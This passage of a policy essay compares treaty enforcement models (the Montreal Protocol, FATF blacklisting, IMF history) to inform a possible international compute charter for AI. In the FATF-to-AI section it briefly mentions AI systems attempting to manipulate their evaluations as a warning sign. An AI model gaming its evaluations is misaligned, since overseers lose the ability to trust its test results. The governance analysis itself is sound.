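Developing countries had more time to comply, and from 1991 the Multilateral Fund paid the extra costs of switching to substitutes. China and India had refused to join without financial help. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

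If a country misses its targets, the secretariat, another member or the country itself can bring the case to a committee of ten parties. The committee recommends a response to the full membership, which can offer help, issue a warning or suspend some of the country's rights under the treaty.

Russia was the procedure's first serious test. In 1995 it told the other parties that it would miss the 1996 deadline for ending CFC production because its economy was in crisis. They responded by linking international aid to regular reporting and to limits on Russian exports of the chemicals. Russia objected to the export limits but kept working with the committee. In 1998 the World Bank and a group of donor governments agreed to pay for closing the factories, and production ended in 2000, about five years late.

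The treaty's formal powers gave the other members something to bargain with, but closing the factories also depended on what members chose to do. Russia counted as a developed country, so it had no claim on the Multilateral Fund, and the donors who paid for the closures did so voluntarily.

Chemistry and economics also helped. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and DuPont, the largest producer, began to support international limits in 1986, when it saw a market for substitutes. American officials estimated that the benefits of cutting CFCs, mainly from fewer skin cancers, would far exceed the costs even if the United States acted alone. The gain from cheating (G in the deterrence model) was therefore probably negative for the United States. This fits the research cited by Downs and colleagues, which found that the early cuts required little of the main polluters.

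Design probably mattered more for countries that had less to gain from acting alone. South Korea had an export industry to protect, while China and India wanted cheap refrigerators for a growing middle class. The trade limits and the Fund changed these governments' incentives, as Keohane's theory predicts. But neither tool could work unless rich countries were willing to pay into the Fund and shut outsiders out of their markets.

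### The CFC-11 emissions

A later breach tested whether violations could be detected. By 2010 every country was supposed to have stopped producing CFC-11, a gas used to expand insulating foam. In May 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that the amount in the air was falling more slowly than it should have been. Annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or roughly 25 per cent, since 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. The measurements suggested that the increase came from eastern Asia.

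That July the Environmental Investigation Agency, a London campaign group, reported that 18 Chinese companies had admitted to its investigators that they used CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

Scientists then narrowed down the source with measurements from Jeju Island in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, where instruments recorded a spike whenever polluted air arrived. The researchers used a weather model to trace where that air had been over the previous days, then looked for the map of emissions that best explained all the spikes. Their study, published in May 2019, found that emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mostly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This rise accounted for 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase. The rest remained unexplained, partly because large parts of the world had no station close enough to detect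 their emissions.

China at first questioned whether the illegal production it had found could account for so much gas. But it inspected foam factories across the country, destroyed illegal production equipment, prosecuted offenders and planned more monitoring of its own. These measures worked quickly, as two studies in 2021 found that by 2019 global emissions had dropped by about 18,000 tonnes a year and emissions from eastern China had returned to their pre-2013 level.

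The treaty's own monitoring contributed little to the discovery. It relies on figures that countries report themselves, and the treaty has no international inspectors who could have visited the factories. Scientists and campaigners found the breach about five years after it began. In the repeated game with the lower temptation payoff, a five-year delay raises the patience needed to keep a promise from 0.5 to 0.87.

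A compute body could not count on the same advantages. CFC-11 spreads through the air around the world, so a laboratory in Hawaii can detect a leak in Shandong, but data centres emit nothing comparable. The Chinese government also had little reason to protect small firms that were breaking Chinese law to save money on foam. It would have far more to lose by exposing a secret cluster that belonged to its own army or to one of its leading AI companies. The episode is good evidence that publicity can move a government that is willing to enforce the rules at home, but much weaker evidence that it can move a government that is itself cheating.

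### Whether reluctant states would grant strong powers

Well-designed powers can help only if governments agree to put them in the charter. A government that would not vote to punish an important trading partner has a reason not to sign a text that punishes the partner without a vote. None of the 28 human rights, humanitarian, maritime and security treaties in Hoffman's sample has enforcement provisions, which suggests that governments often reject such powers. Downs and colleagues' account of why leaders prefer mild penalties would explain this.

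But the two decisions are different. At the vote, a government knows who cheated and which of its own exports are at stake, while at the signing it is thinking about a future case in which it might be the accuser or the accused. Keohane compares this to the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose rules without knowing their own place in society. The comparison fits compute less well, because only a few countries can train the largest models, and Washington and Beijing know that the rules would mostly apply to them.

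A government may also want to bind its successors. Ministers who expect domestic AI companies to lobby them heavily over each decision could also prefer a rule that gives them no discretion.

Some evidence suggests that strong provisions do not deter countries from joining a treaty. Bernauer's *On Commitment Levels and Compliance Mechanisms* examined more than 200 global environmental treaties and found that those with monitoring and enforcement mechanisms attracted about as many ratifications as those without. But the study covers only concluded treaties. If negotiators dropped an enforcement clause because a major country objected, the treaty would count as one without enforcement, and the data would not record the objection.

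Drafters can also start with modest limits and make them easy to tighten. The Montreal Protocol originally aimed to halve CFC use, and three years later its members agreed to phase CFCs out completely. Christoph makes a similar point about the EU's carbon market, which began with too many permits. Regulators later tightened the cap, and the emissions it covers have fallen by about 47 per cent. An AI charter could begin with a threshold that hardly constrains anyone and let a two-thirds majority lower it. Members would commit to less at signing, although a state that foresees the later votes may object to the voting rule instead.

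A state facing an automatic penalty might still escape it by withdrawing, since treaties usually let members leave. A charter could require a year's notice and then treat the departing state like any other outsider, with no access to members' chips. That would discourage withdrawal for as long as the countries that make the chips kept refusing to sell to it.

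## The case for building cooperation with few formal powers

Trade bans and automatic penalties suit states that break treaties because they gain from it. Chayes and Chayes (1993) argued in *On Compliance* that states rarely break treaties for this reason. They thought most breaches come from unclear rules, from governments that cannot carry out what they signed, or from changes that take time. Reporting, technical help and persuasion can deal with these problems. Sanctions are costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect, so governments seldom use them.

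Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes admitted in "On Compliance" that nobody can prove how often states keep their promises. It is unclear, for example, how to weigh Iraq's respect for its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They therefore made it a working assumption that states tend to comply, and gave reasons for it. Officials have little time to recalculate the costs and benefits of every treaty, so they usually follow the existing rule. The ministries that must carry out a treaty also help to negotiate it, which makes the result easier for them to accept. Downs and colleagues would reply that many treaties are easy to keep because they ask for little.

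### Why governments break rules they meant to keep

The 1972 US–Soviet treaty on missile defences shows how unclear wording causes trouble. The treaty required early-warning radars to stand on the edge of each country's territory and face outward. The Soviet Union put some as far as 400 kilometres from the border, and the United States did not react. The Soviet Union then built one near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border, and some observers thought the earlier silence had encouraged it. The Reagan administration judged its own missile-defence tests against classified rules that Soviet lawyers had not seen.

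A compute charter would raise questions of interpretation. Suppose it requires a licence for any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. A company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, releases it, and six months later trains it further with another 3 × 10²⁵. The two stages together exceed the limit, but neither does alone, so members could disagree about whether they count as one run. A technical committee that could answer such questions within weeks might prevent more disputes than a penalty clause would.

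Weak capacity is a separate problem. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, only about half of its members had fully reported their CFC consumption. Chayes and Chayes note that most of the others were developing countries that could not report fully without technical help. Rich countries fail too. UN inspectors discovered that Iraq's nuclear weapons programme had bought from suppliers in the United States and West Germany, although both governments presumably had the will and the means to control such exports.

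Their point about time fits AI less well. The ozone treaties began in 1985 with a convention that required only cooperation on research and information, and limits came later. A compute body could start the same way, but the hidden cluster described earlier would pass 10²⁶ FLOP in about two months.

Chayes and Chayes also thought that a treaty needs only an "acceptable" level of compliance. Drivers on American highways average perhaps ten miles an hour over the limit, and the police tolerate it. Security treaties require stricter compliance, but their parties still tolerate some breaches. The United States complained for years about the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, which breached the missile-defence treaty, and made progress on new arms agreements depend on resolving the issue. The treaty stayed in force throughout, and the Soviet government eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove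 the radar.

Washington could safely wait because one radar did not give the Soviet Union a national missile defence, but a single hidden cluster might be enough to train the model that a charter was meant to prevent. The argument that states break agreements because they lack capacity also applies least to the two countries that matter most. The United States and China have plenty of engineers and lawyers, so nobody would blame confusion if either concealed 50,000 chips.

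### How the Financial Action Task Force works

The best-known example of a body with few formal powers is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. The G7 countries created it in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration, so no parliament had to ratify it. It began with 16 members and now has 40, including every major financial centre, and about 200 jurisdictions have promised to apply its standards, according to Trager. It has 65 staff in Paris, according to Lawfare.

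The FATF's members first agree on what national laws should require, such as that banks find out who really owns an account and report suspicious payments to the authorities. Roughly every ten years, outside experts then review each country in a "mutual evaluation". They compare the country's laws with a manual of nearly 200 pages and visit to see whether regulators and banks apply them. The members discuss the experts' report and publish it.

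The FATF can put a country on its grey list, which means closer monitoring, if the country has serious weaknesses but has promised to fix them. Its black list is for countries that are not cooperating. By the mid-2020s, the FATF had called for full countermeasures only against Iran and North Korea.

The FATF cannot fine anyone, and grey-listing does not formally restrict any transaction. The penalty comes mainly from banks. Members must make their banks check dealings with blacklisted countries more closely, and a bank that mishandles a risky customer can face fines in the billions and lose the relationships it needs to clear dollar payments. Turning the customer away is often cheaper than checking them. Banks may also be cautious with grey-listed countries, because those countries could later be blacklisted.

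None of this existed at the start. The founders relied on peer review and rejected the idea of blacklists. The organisation began listing countries only in 2000, after eleven years of agreeing on standards and reviewing its own members. It could also move quickly, and adopted new rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001.

### What listing does to money and laws

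Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, argued that blacklists work because banks and investors use them to identify risky countries. Using quarterly banking data from 2010 to 2015, she found that listing was associated with a fall of about 14 per cent in cross-border bank liabilities, one measure of international lending.

That result has not held up well. Gaps in the economic data had left only 10 of the 47 listed countries in the calculation. When other researchers repeated it with all 47, the fall shrank to less than 3 per cent and was no longer statistically significant. They also found no reliable effect on foreign direct investment or portfolio flows. Their interviews with people who screen customers for banks suggested that the FATF lists have little effect because banks consult dozens or even hundreds of lists and buy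 detailed files on individual customers, which are much more informative than a country's name. None of the 107 questions in a standard questionnaire that large banks use to vet one another mentions the FATF lists.

Other studies do find an effect. In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, Kida and Paetzold (2021) studied 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017 and estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. They used machine learning to choose which of many economic variables to hold constant, so that they would not attribute to grey-listing a fall that had another cause.

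Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, used a similar method and then tested for a sudden change on the date of publication. Inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP by the first method and by 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points by the second. For a country that produces $100 billion a quarter, that is a loss of $1.2 billion to $2.6 billion. Their figures are lower than Kida and Paetzold's partly because they tried to exclude what banks had already done during the review. Countries that left the list recovered only 40 to 70 per cent of the loss.

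The losses were concentrated in emerging and developing economies, and in countries more open to trade and foreign capital. Lagarda and Verastegui also cite a study of monthly payment messages between banks, in which grey-listed countries received 7 to 10 per cent fewer payments but sent about as many as before. Together, the studies suggest that listing probably does moderate harm to poorer countries that depend on foreign banks. They provide little evidence about its effect on a large, rich country.

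Governments clearly fear the lists, whatever the true cost. One official compared the prospect of blacklisting to a gun to the head.

Morse argued in *The Bankers' Blacklist* that pressure also comes from inside the country, because banks that lose foreign business lobby their own government for new laws, which leads to "deep and significant compliance improvements". In the deterrence model above, a government responds to the loss it expects, so a list can change its conduct even if banks would barely have reacted to it. Such a threat is fragile, though, because if a few governments ignored it and suffered nothing, others would see that they could do the same.

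The improvements are hard to credit to the list alone. Grey-listed countries have already promised to reform, so some would have changed their laws anyway. New laws may also change little in practice. The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers and sent suspicious requests to financial and corporate service firms around the world. Mentioning the FATF made no significant difference to how the firms responded, and firms in the leading financial centres were among the worst offenders. The FATF's current round of reviews, which began in late 2025, puts more weight on whether the rules work.

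### From money laundering to AI

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization along these lines. The organization would certify jurisdictions, meaning countries and their regulatory systems, and leave companies to national regulators. The proposal draws on the UN agencies for aviation and shipping, which set standards that governments then apply.

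Under the plan, members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. National regulators would deal with the companies, which should ease fears that foreign inspectors might take trade secrets. Countries without the necessary experts could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them. The plan would cover only civilian AI, not systems that governments build for their armed forces or intelligence services.

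The certification scheme's cleverest feature is that a country could lose its own certificate if it failed to enforce the trade limits. A member that could earn $1 billion by selling chips to an uncertified country would refuse the sale if decertification would lose it $5 billion in trade with other members. Sanctions usually fail because each government leaves the cost to others, but under this scheme governments would have to act together to avoid enforcing the rules. Several large members might do that, however, and the rest could hardly decertify all of them.

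Trager, who co-directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, returned to the idea in *Foreign Affairs* in December 2026. He sees little hope of a binding US–Chinese treaty on the pace of AI development for now, but thinks governments could set up a standards body within months through a summit declaration. Its standards might ban the release of models that pose serious biological risks and require companies to accept outside safety evaluations. They might also allow AI to develop its own successors only under strict supervision, with a way to stop the process.

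The body would judge governments by their laws, which are public. Trager points out that it would not need to send anyone to California to learn whether the United States requires companies to report AI incidents. It would certify countries that met the standards and name those that did not, and members would trade AI technology only with certified countries. If a country did not meet the standards, the Netherlands could withhold lithography machines from it, Germany optical equipment, South Korea memory, and Japan and Taiwan chipmaking materials.

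Companies that rent out computing power would play the role that banks play in controls on money laundering. According to *"Сив списък" за AI като при прането на пари*, a Bulgarian summary of the article, they would analyse activity on their systems and report breaches. Since every member would impose the same duty, providers need not fear losing customers to rivals that monitor less. The members could later add a register of computing power.

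Wagman, who once chaired the FATF's risk group, suggests that such a body might watch for signs such as unusual jumps in chip use, attempts by AI systems to manipulate their evaluations, and rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI does by itself. Governments would agree beforehand which development work must slow or stop when these signs appeared. She thinks that is easier to negotiate than a permanent limit on the pace of development.

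### Where the comparison breaks down

The FATF's experience suggests that the new body should not rely on reading a country's laws, even though that is easy to do. A government could pass a strong AI law and give its regulator too few staff to enforce it. To find out whether a law is enforced, the body would need something like the FATF's visits, with reviewers who could talk to regulators and companies and examine past cases.

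Compute providers also differ from banks, which usually have no stake in a suspicious customer's business beyond their fees. Google runs data centres for its own models, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google have all invested in AI companies that rent their computing power. Such a provider would sometimes have to report itself or a company it partly owns. Heavy fines might make it do so, but only if a government were willing to impose them on some of its most valuable companies.

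The penalty also works differently. Once a regulator has made risky customers expensive, a bank drops them to protect itself, without a minister having to decide. A chip exporter usually wants the sale, so someone in government has to refuse the licence, explain the lost revenue and do it again the following year. Members of the AI body would face fewer votes on punishing a particular country, but they would have to enforce trade rules against their own companies day after day.

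The hidden cluster described earlier would expose most of these weaknesses at once.

| Step | How Trager's body would handle it | What happens with a secret state cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Declare | Companies report to national regulators | The state leaves the site out |
| Detect | Compute providers report their customers | The state owns the chips, so no outside provider sees the work |
| Inspect | National regulators inspect | The inspectors answer to the suspected state |
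| Find | The body assesses the country's laws | The laws may be in perfect order |
| Decide | Members list the country | A powerful member may block the decision |
| Respond | Members stop trading AI technology with it | The effect depends on how much it needs to import |

Trager concedes that, without chip tracking and on-site inspections, the arrangement could not verify compliance as strictly as nuclear arms control does, or stop secret state programmes. His proposal is better suited to dealing with a company that wants to cut corners on safety and sell the result abroad.

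### Whether anyone could exclude the United States or China

The FATF has constrained some of its own members. In 2000 it threatened to suspend Austria, a founding member, for allowing anonymous savings accounts, and Austria abolished them. It grey-listed Turkey in 2021 and South Africa in 2023, and both made reforms to get off the list.

The FATF has had less influence over the most powerful countries. A 2016 review gave the United States the lowest possible rating for transparency about who owns companies, but good marks in other areas kept it off the grey list. Congress passed a law in 2021 requiring companies to disclose their owners, and the FATF raised the rating three years later. The review may have helped to produce the law, which is the kind of influence that Chayes and Chayes had in mind, but it did not stop the US Treasury, under a new administration, from exempting American companies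 in March 2025. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 after the invasion of Ukraine, but by late 2025 it had not put Russia on its grey list or its black list, despite repeated Ukrainian requests.

An FATF listing also gets much of its force from the dollar, because foreign banks need access to the American financial system and American regulators are prepared to punish those that misuse it. The Pacific island of Nauru reformed its banking laws after the FATF listed it, but it was also under a US embargo. No other country could threaten the United States in the same way.

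Trager bases his answer on the AI supply chain, which is more evenly spread. Neither Washington nor Beijing controls every machine and material that advanced chips require, and both want to sell AI abroad. He expects pressure from suppliers and large markets to push them to join, and membership to make their technology easier to export. If they stayed out, their companies would still have to follow the rules to keep customers and suppliers in Europe, India, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Gulf.

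Companies might plausibly cooperate to keep access to member countries' markets. Suppose an American developer earns $10 billion a year in those countries, and outside evaluations and the delays they cause would cost it $1 billion a year. It would accept the evaluations to keep that revenue, even if Washington had refused to join. *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (LaForge and Orr, 2026) similarly argues that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea and Brazil could open their combined markets only to companies that met common safety requirements.

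The threat of a listing is much weaker against governments. The United States and China own more than four-fifths of the world's AI computing power, so countries that cut both of them off would share less than a fifth. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan also depend on American military protection, and their chip industries rely on American technology. A military programme has no foreign customers to lose, and a listing might hurt China less because export controls already deny it the most advanced lithography machines.

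Trager would give both countries permanent seats in a core group that decides by consensus, but would not exempt either from the standards. This arrangement would make joining more attractive, but would presumably also let each country block its own listing. The 2023 proposal had a broader board, with seats for technical experts, civil society, and states without leading AI companies.

A former OECD official writing in IPS Journal points to a possible way to stop countries from vetoing reports on themselves. Under the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention, members approve each country's assessment by "consensus minus one", so the assessed country cannot block it, though a single ally still could. The same article describes how the OECD's 2021 agreement on a minimum corporate tax unravelled after President Trump withdrew the United States from it. Any arrangement that governments can leave as easily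 as they joined runs the same risk.

In *How the US and China Can Cooperate to Reduce Urgent AI Risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander propose an even less formal arrangement, in which American and Chinese experts would compare testing methods and safeguards without binding commitments. They would keep export controls out of the talks. This could clear up misunderstandings and spread good practice, but neither side would learn whether the other had an undisclosed computing cluster.

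Trager's proposed register might be more useful in the long run than the list itself. Sales records alone leave many chips untraced. If members recorded each new chip and its owner from the start, later inspectors would have far fewer missing chips to look for. Trager and colleagues suggested in 2023 that each chip carry a unique identification number for this purpose. The register would cover Chinese-made chips and American military purchases only if Beijing and Washington agreed to report them.

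## The International Monetary Fund: unused powers and help that no rule required

The International Monetary Fund (the IMF, or the Fund) began with many powers, unlike the Financial Action Task Force, which began with almost none and built up its influence over a decade. The Fund's founding treaty gave it a say over every member's exchange rate, a pool of money to lend, and a rule meant to put pressure on countries that sold far more abroad than they bought, which it never applied. Most of the dollars that Western Europe received after the war came from American decisions that no treaty required.

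### The bargain of 1944

Delegates from 44 countries met at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, in July 1944. They wanted to avoid a return to the 1930s, when governments had devalued their currencies to undercut each other's exports and rationed foreign money. Their treaty, printed in the Supreme Court of the Philippines' *Bretton Woods Agreements* (1945), required each member to set a "par value" for its currency in gold or US dollars and keep market rates within 1 per cent of it. A government could change the par value only to correct a "fundamental disequilibrium", which the treaty did not define. The Fund could not object to the first 10 per cent of change. It had 72 hours to answer a request for up to another 10 per cent, and longer for anything larger.

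A country that imports more than it exports eventually runs short of foreign currency and has trouble holding its exchange rate. The Fund's pool was meant to give such a country time. Each member paid in a sum called its quota, up to a quarter of it in gold and the rest in its own currency. The member could then buy other members' currencies with its own, normally up to 25 per cent of its quota a year. India, for example, had a quota of $400 million. If it paid in gold worth $100 million and rupees worth $300 million, it could buy up to $100 million of foreign currency a year for five years. The Fund would then hold rupees worth $800 million, the limit of twice India's quota.

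The main dispute was over whether countries in surplus or countries in deficit should have to adjust. One country's surplus is another's deficit, so either side can correct the imbalance. But a country in deficit has to act when its money runs out, while a country in surplus can wait.

John Maynard Keynes, who negotiated for a heavily indebted Britain, proposed a clearing union in which deficit countries could overdraw automatically and surplus countries would pay a charge on large credit balances. Harry Dexter White of the US Treasury wanted a smaller pool of money. The Bank of England's *The International Monetary Fund* contrasts the automatic access in Keynes's plan, within generous limits, with the controlled and supervised access in White's. The Spectator (1947) noted that Keynes's plan put pressure on both debtors and creditors, while White's put pressure only on debtors.

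White's version mostly prevailed because the United States would supply the money. Under Keynes's plan, the country might have had to provide more than $20 billion in credit, compared with its quota of $2.75 billion in the Fund.

### The scarce-currency clause

Keynes did get one rule aimed at creditors. Article VII dealt with a currency that other countries badly needed and could not earn, which in 1944 meant the dollar. Patalano (2019), in *Surplus country adjustment*, describes it as an automatic mechanism for making surplus countries adjust, which makes it similar to the automatic triggers that some people want in a compute charter.

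The clause worked in stages. When a general shortage of a currency was developing, the Fund could publish a report explaining the causes and suggesting remedies, which a representative of the country concerned would help write. To refill its own stock of the currency, the Fund could also require the country to sell it some for gold, or ask for a loan, which the country could refuse.

If demand for a member's currency seriously threatened the Fund's ability to supply it, the Fund had to declare the currency scarce and ration what remained. The declaration allowed every other member to limit dealings in that currency until the shortage ended. Members had to consult the Fund first and could limit dealings only as much as needed to bring demand into line with supply, but otherwise they chose the limits themselves.

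If the Fund had declared the dollar scarce in 1947, France could have refused its importers dollars for American tractors while selling them pounds for British ones. American manufacturers would have lost sales, giving Washington a reason to buy more from abroad or lend more.

According to a Reuters report from that August, in Papers Past's *Temporary Assistance*, a diplomat thought the Fund might soon declare the dollar scarce so that Britain and others could discriminate against American imports. The report added that a declaration might also free Britain for a time from its promise to exchange pounds for dollars. The Fund made no such declaration then or later.

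Economists disagreed about whether there was a dollar shortage. Dellas and Tavlas recall that Roy Harrod, a British economist and friend of Keynes, dismissed the idea in 1947 as "collective effrontery" but had accepted it by 1953. Milton Friedman and Frank Graham blamed governments for refusing to let the price of the dollar rise, which they argued would have brought supply and demand into balance. But the treaty fixed exchange rates, and in 1947 the United States sold about $11 billion more in goods and services than it bought.

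The drafters' wording of the trigger mattered more than this argument, because the trigger depended on the Fund's own stock of dollars, not on how badly the world needed them. In early 1948 Andrew Overby, the American director on the Fund's board, reviewed its lending in a secret paper, *Memorandum by the United States Executive Director of the International Monetary Fund*. He reported that the Fund had sold $500 million in a year, about a seventh of the gold and dollars it had started with. He thought a liberal policy could raise this to about $1 billion a year, and at that rate the remaining $3 billion would have lasted about three years.

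Whoever controlled the Fund's lending therefore also controlled the trigger. In April 1948 the board almost stopped lending dollars to Western Europe, and the Fund never came close to running out of them.

European governments also had little to gain from a declaration. A separate article let them keep their wartime currency controls during a transition period, so most could already restrict spending on American goods. And a formal finding that American surpluses were the problem would have been awkward while Congress was considering billions of dollars in aid.

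The same weakness could appear in a compute charter. Suppose the charter automatically banned chip sales to any member where inspectors had found 10,000 undeclared chips. Members that wanted to keep selling could fund so few inspections that they never turned up that many, and the ban would never take effect.

### Britain's convertibility crisis and Marshall aid

Before the Marshall Plan, the United States tried to restore normal payments by lending Britain $3.75 billion in 1946, on condition that sterling become convertible within a year. Convertibility meant that foreigners who earned pounds could exchange them for dollars. Britain complied on 15 July 1947. Countries that had sold goods to Britain quickly turned their pounds into dollars, because they wanted American machinery and food that Britain could not supply. On 20 August, with most of the loan gone, the British government suspended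 convertibility.

This is probably the best example of what Gardner called legalism. The obligation was exact and Britain met it on time, but Britain could not keep meeting it because of a dollar shortage that the obligation did nothing to relieve.

In June 1947 the US Secretary of State, George Marshall, had offered Europe a programme of aid, which Congress approved in April 1948. Over the next four years the United States gave about $13 billion, mostly as grants, equal to about 5 per cent of its national output in 1948. According to Overby's figures, the Fund had sold the same countries $475 million of currency in its first year of lending, so the aid was about 27 times as large.

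Historians disagree about how much of Europe's recovery the aid caused. The aid came to only 2 or 3 per cent of the recipients' income in a typical year, and industrial production was already rising before it arrived. But it paid for dollar imports that the Fund could not have financed. Overby admitted that the Fund was not designed for imbalances on this scale.

The aid also sidelined the Fund. On 5 April 1948, two days after President Truman signed the aid law, the Fund's board decided that recipients should ask it for dollars only in "exceptional or unforeseen cases". Hansard (1948), the record of the British Parliament, gives one example: a country that was financing a large surplus with some trading partners while using up its own gold and dollars to pay others.

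Overby had argued that the Fund should save its money until the aid ended. He also feared that Congress would object if the Fund gave Europeans extra dollars to buy American goods that were scarce at home.

The treaty had said that members "shall be entitled" to buy currency if they met certain conditions, but the April decision took away much of the value of that right without amending the treaty. American influence was usually informal. Overby wrote that no one on the board would ordinarily oppose a member's request unless the United States took the lead. When the United States wanted tighter terms in November 1949, *International Monetary Fund Is Tightening Up Its Dollar Aid To Member Countries*, a newspaper report in Papers Past, explained that the country had enough votes to make a formal decision unnecessary. In 1950 the Fund made no loans.

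### The European Payments Union

Besides lacking dollars, European countries had trouble paying one another. In the late 1940s most European trade ran through bilateral agreements, under which each pair of countries tried to balance its accounts. France could not use a surplus with Italy to pay for a deficit with Belgium, so governments restricted imports from some neighbours even when they had surpluses with others.

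In 1950, 18 countries set up the European Payments Union to cancel these debts against each other. Suppose that in one month France owes Italy $50 million, Italy owes Belgium $50 million and Belgium owes France $30 million. Settling each debt separately takes $130 million. When the Union offsets the debts, Italy's debts and credits balance, and France pays the Union $20 million, which the Union pays to Belgium.

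Countries settled these monthly balances partly in gold or dollars and partly on credit. Each had a quota, divided into five equal slices. A debtor paid no gold on the first slice of its deficits, then paid 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent in gold on the next four. A creditor received no gold on the first slice of its surpluses and half of the rest in gold. With a quota of $500 million, a country that ran up deficits of $300 million paid $60 million in gold and owed the rest. A country with surpluses of $300 million received $100 million in gold and had to lend the other $200 million.

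This put some of the burden on creditors, as Keynes had wanted. The United States contributed $350 million in working capital, which helped cover the difference when the Union paid out more gold than it received.

West Germany tested the arrangement almost immediately. Its manufacturers rushed to buy raw materials after the Korean War began, and within months the country's deficits had nearly used up its quota. The Union's managing board sent two outside experts, then recommended a special credit of $120 million on condition that Germany tighten its economic policy. Germany also suspended its commitments to liberalize imports from the other members, and they tolerated this for a while. By the spring of 1951 Germany was in surplus, and it repaid the credit early.

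Members removed restrictions on each other's goods much faster than on American ones, so the United States helped pay for a scheme that discriminated against its own exporters. It had accepted similar discrimination in Article VII, but this time it controlled the timing and could present its consent as help for Europe.

The discrimination lasted longer than the planners of 1944 had expected. They had thought the transition would take about five years from the start of the Fund's operations. Britain and the main continental economies made their currencies convertible for foreigners only in December 1958, when they also closed the Union. Most of them formally accepted the Fund's ban on payment restrictions in 1961.

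### Penalties for open breaches

The Fund did use some of its powers. In January 1948 France introduced several exchange rates at once, despite the Fund's objections. Under the treaty, a member that changed its exchange rate without authorisation lost access to the Fund's money unless the Fund decided otherwise. France did not regain access until 1954.

The Fund applied the penalty as written, but it had little effect. France could normally have bought about $130 million a year from the Fund, and the April decision would have stopped most of that anyway. Over the following four years, France received more than $2 billion in Marshall aid. In the deterrence model, detection was certain and action followed, but the loss, L, was tiny because another source of money had replaced the Fund's.

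Canada suffered even less for letting its dollar float in September 1950, although the treaty required a fixed par value. So much American capital was flowing in that the government could not hold the old rate without fuelling inflation. The Fund expressed regret but imposed no penalty, and Canada did not return to a par value until 1962. Other members may have tolerated the float because it did them little harm.

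Article VIII obliges members to give the Fund data on their gold, trade, prices and national income. Communist Czechoslovakia, the only country the Fund has expelled, lost its membership in 1954 after withholding its figures on grounds of national security. A government that considers its largest compute clusters a military secret could withhold its declarations for the same reason, and expelling it would leave the other members knowing no more than before.

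The United States could also put strong pressure on a member by withholding support for a Fund loan. During the Suez crisis of 1956, Britain was losing reserves and needed help. The United States would not support a request to the Fund until Britain agreed to withdraw its troops from Egypt. The Fund's rules were the same as a month earlier, but within days of Britain announcing the withdrawal, it agreed to provide $561 million immediately and another $739 million if required.

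### Support for the dollar and the crisis of August 1971

Convertibility created a new weakness. The United States had promised to sell gold to foreign governments at $35 an ounce. As Europe and Japan recovered, their central banks accumulated dollars, while American gold reserves fell from about $24 billion in 1949 to about $10 billion in 1971. If every government holding dollars had asked for gold at once, the United States would not have had nearly enough.

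In the 1960s, governments built several defences that the 1944 treaty did not provide for. In 1961 the United States and seven European countries began to sell gold jointly whenever its price in London looked likely to rise. The following year, ten countries promised to lend the Fund up to $6 billion if it ran short, although each kept the right to refuse a particular request.

The US Federal Reserve also set up swap lines with other central banks. In a swap, the Federal Reserve might give the Bank of England dollars for pounds, and the two banks would reverse the exchange three months later at the same rate. A central bank could arrange this by telephone, without a vote in the Fund. When speculators attacked sterling in November 1964, central bankers raised $3 billion in about a day, more than twice Britain's original Fund quota.

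These arrangements lasted only as long as countries found them worthwhile. France left the gold scheme in 1967, and the remaining members abandoned it in March 1968 after losing large amounts of gold to speculators.

On 15 August 1971 President Nixon announced on television that the United States would stop selling gold to foreign governments. He also imposed a 10 per cent charge on imports, to last until other countries changed their exchange rates. The Fund's managing director, Pierre-Paul Schweitzer, heard the news shortly before the public did.

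The breach was obvious, but the Fund had no penalty that would hurt the United States. It could bar the country from borrowing, which it did not need to do, or ask it to leave and lose the Fund's largest contributor. That December, Japan and West Germany agreed to raise the value of their currencies against the dollar, and Nixon dropped the import charge. Surplus countries had finally adjusted under pressure, but the pressure came from an import charge that the United States had imposed on its own authority. The Fund did not use the clause written for that purpose. By March 1973 the major currencies were floating.

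### Surveillance since 1978

A new Article IV, in force since 1978, lets members choose any exchange rate arrangement except one based on gold. In return, they must cooperate with the Fund's "surveillance", meaning regular reviews of their policies. The IMF's *Article IV of the Fund's Articles of Agreement* (2006), a paper by its legal department, explains that a small group of countries negotiated the text privately and presented it to the board, where some directors and staff complained that it was vague.

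The lawyers distinguish "soft" duties on domestic policy, which require a member only to try, from a "hard" duty not to manipulate exchange rates for unfair advantage. To find manipulation, the Fund must establish the government's intent. It need not accept the government's account, but a finance ministry can nearly always offer an innocent reason for holding its currency down, and the Fund has never made such a finding. A compute charter could avoid this problem by limiting training runs in FLOP instead of banning those "for military purposes."

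In 1979 the board allowed the managing director to open a "supplemental consultation" between regular reviews with a country whose exchange rate caused concern. According to the IMF's official history of the 1990s, this happened twice, with Sweden in 1982, after a devaluation that its neighbours thought excessive, and with Korea in 1987, when its cheap currency was causing friction with the United States. Governments came to see such a consultation as an accusation, so staff avoided proposing one. The board rewrote the rule in 1993 to sound neutral, but nobody used it for the rest of the decade.

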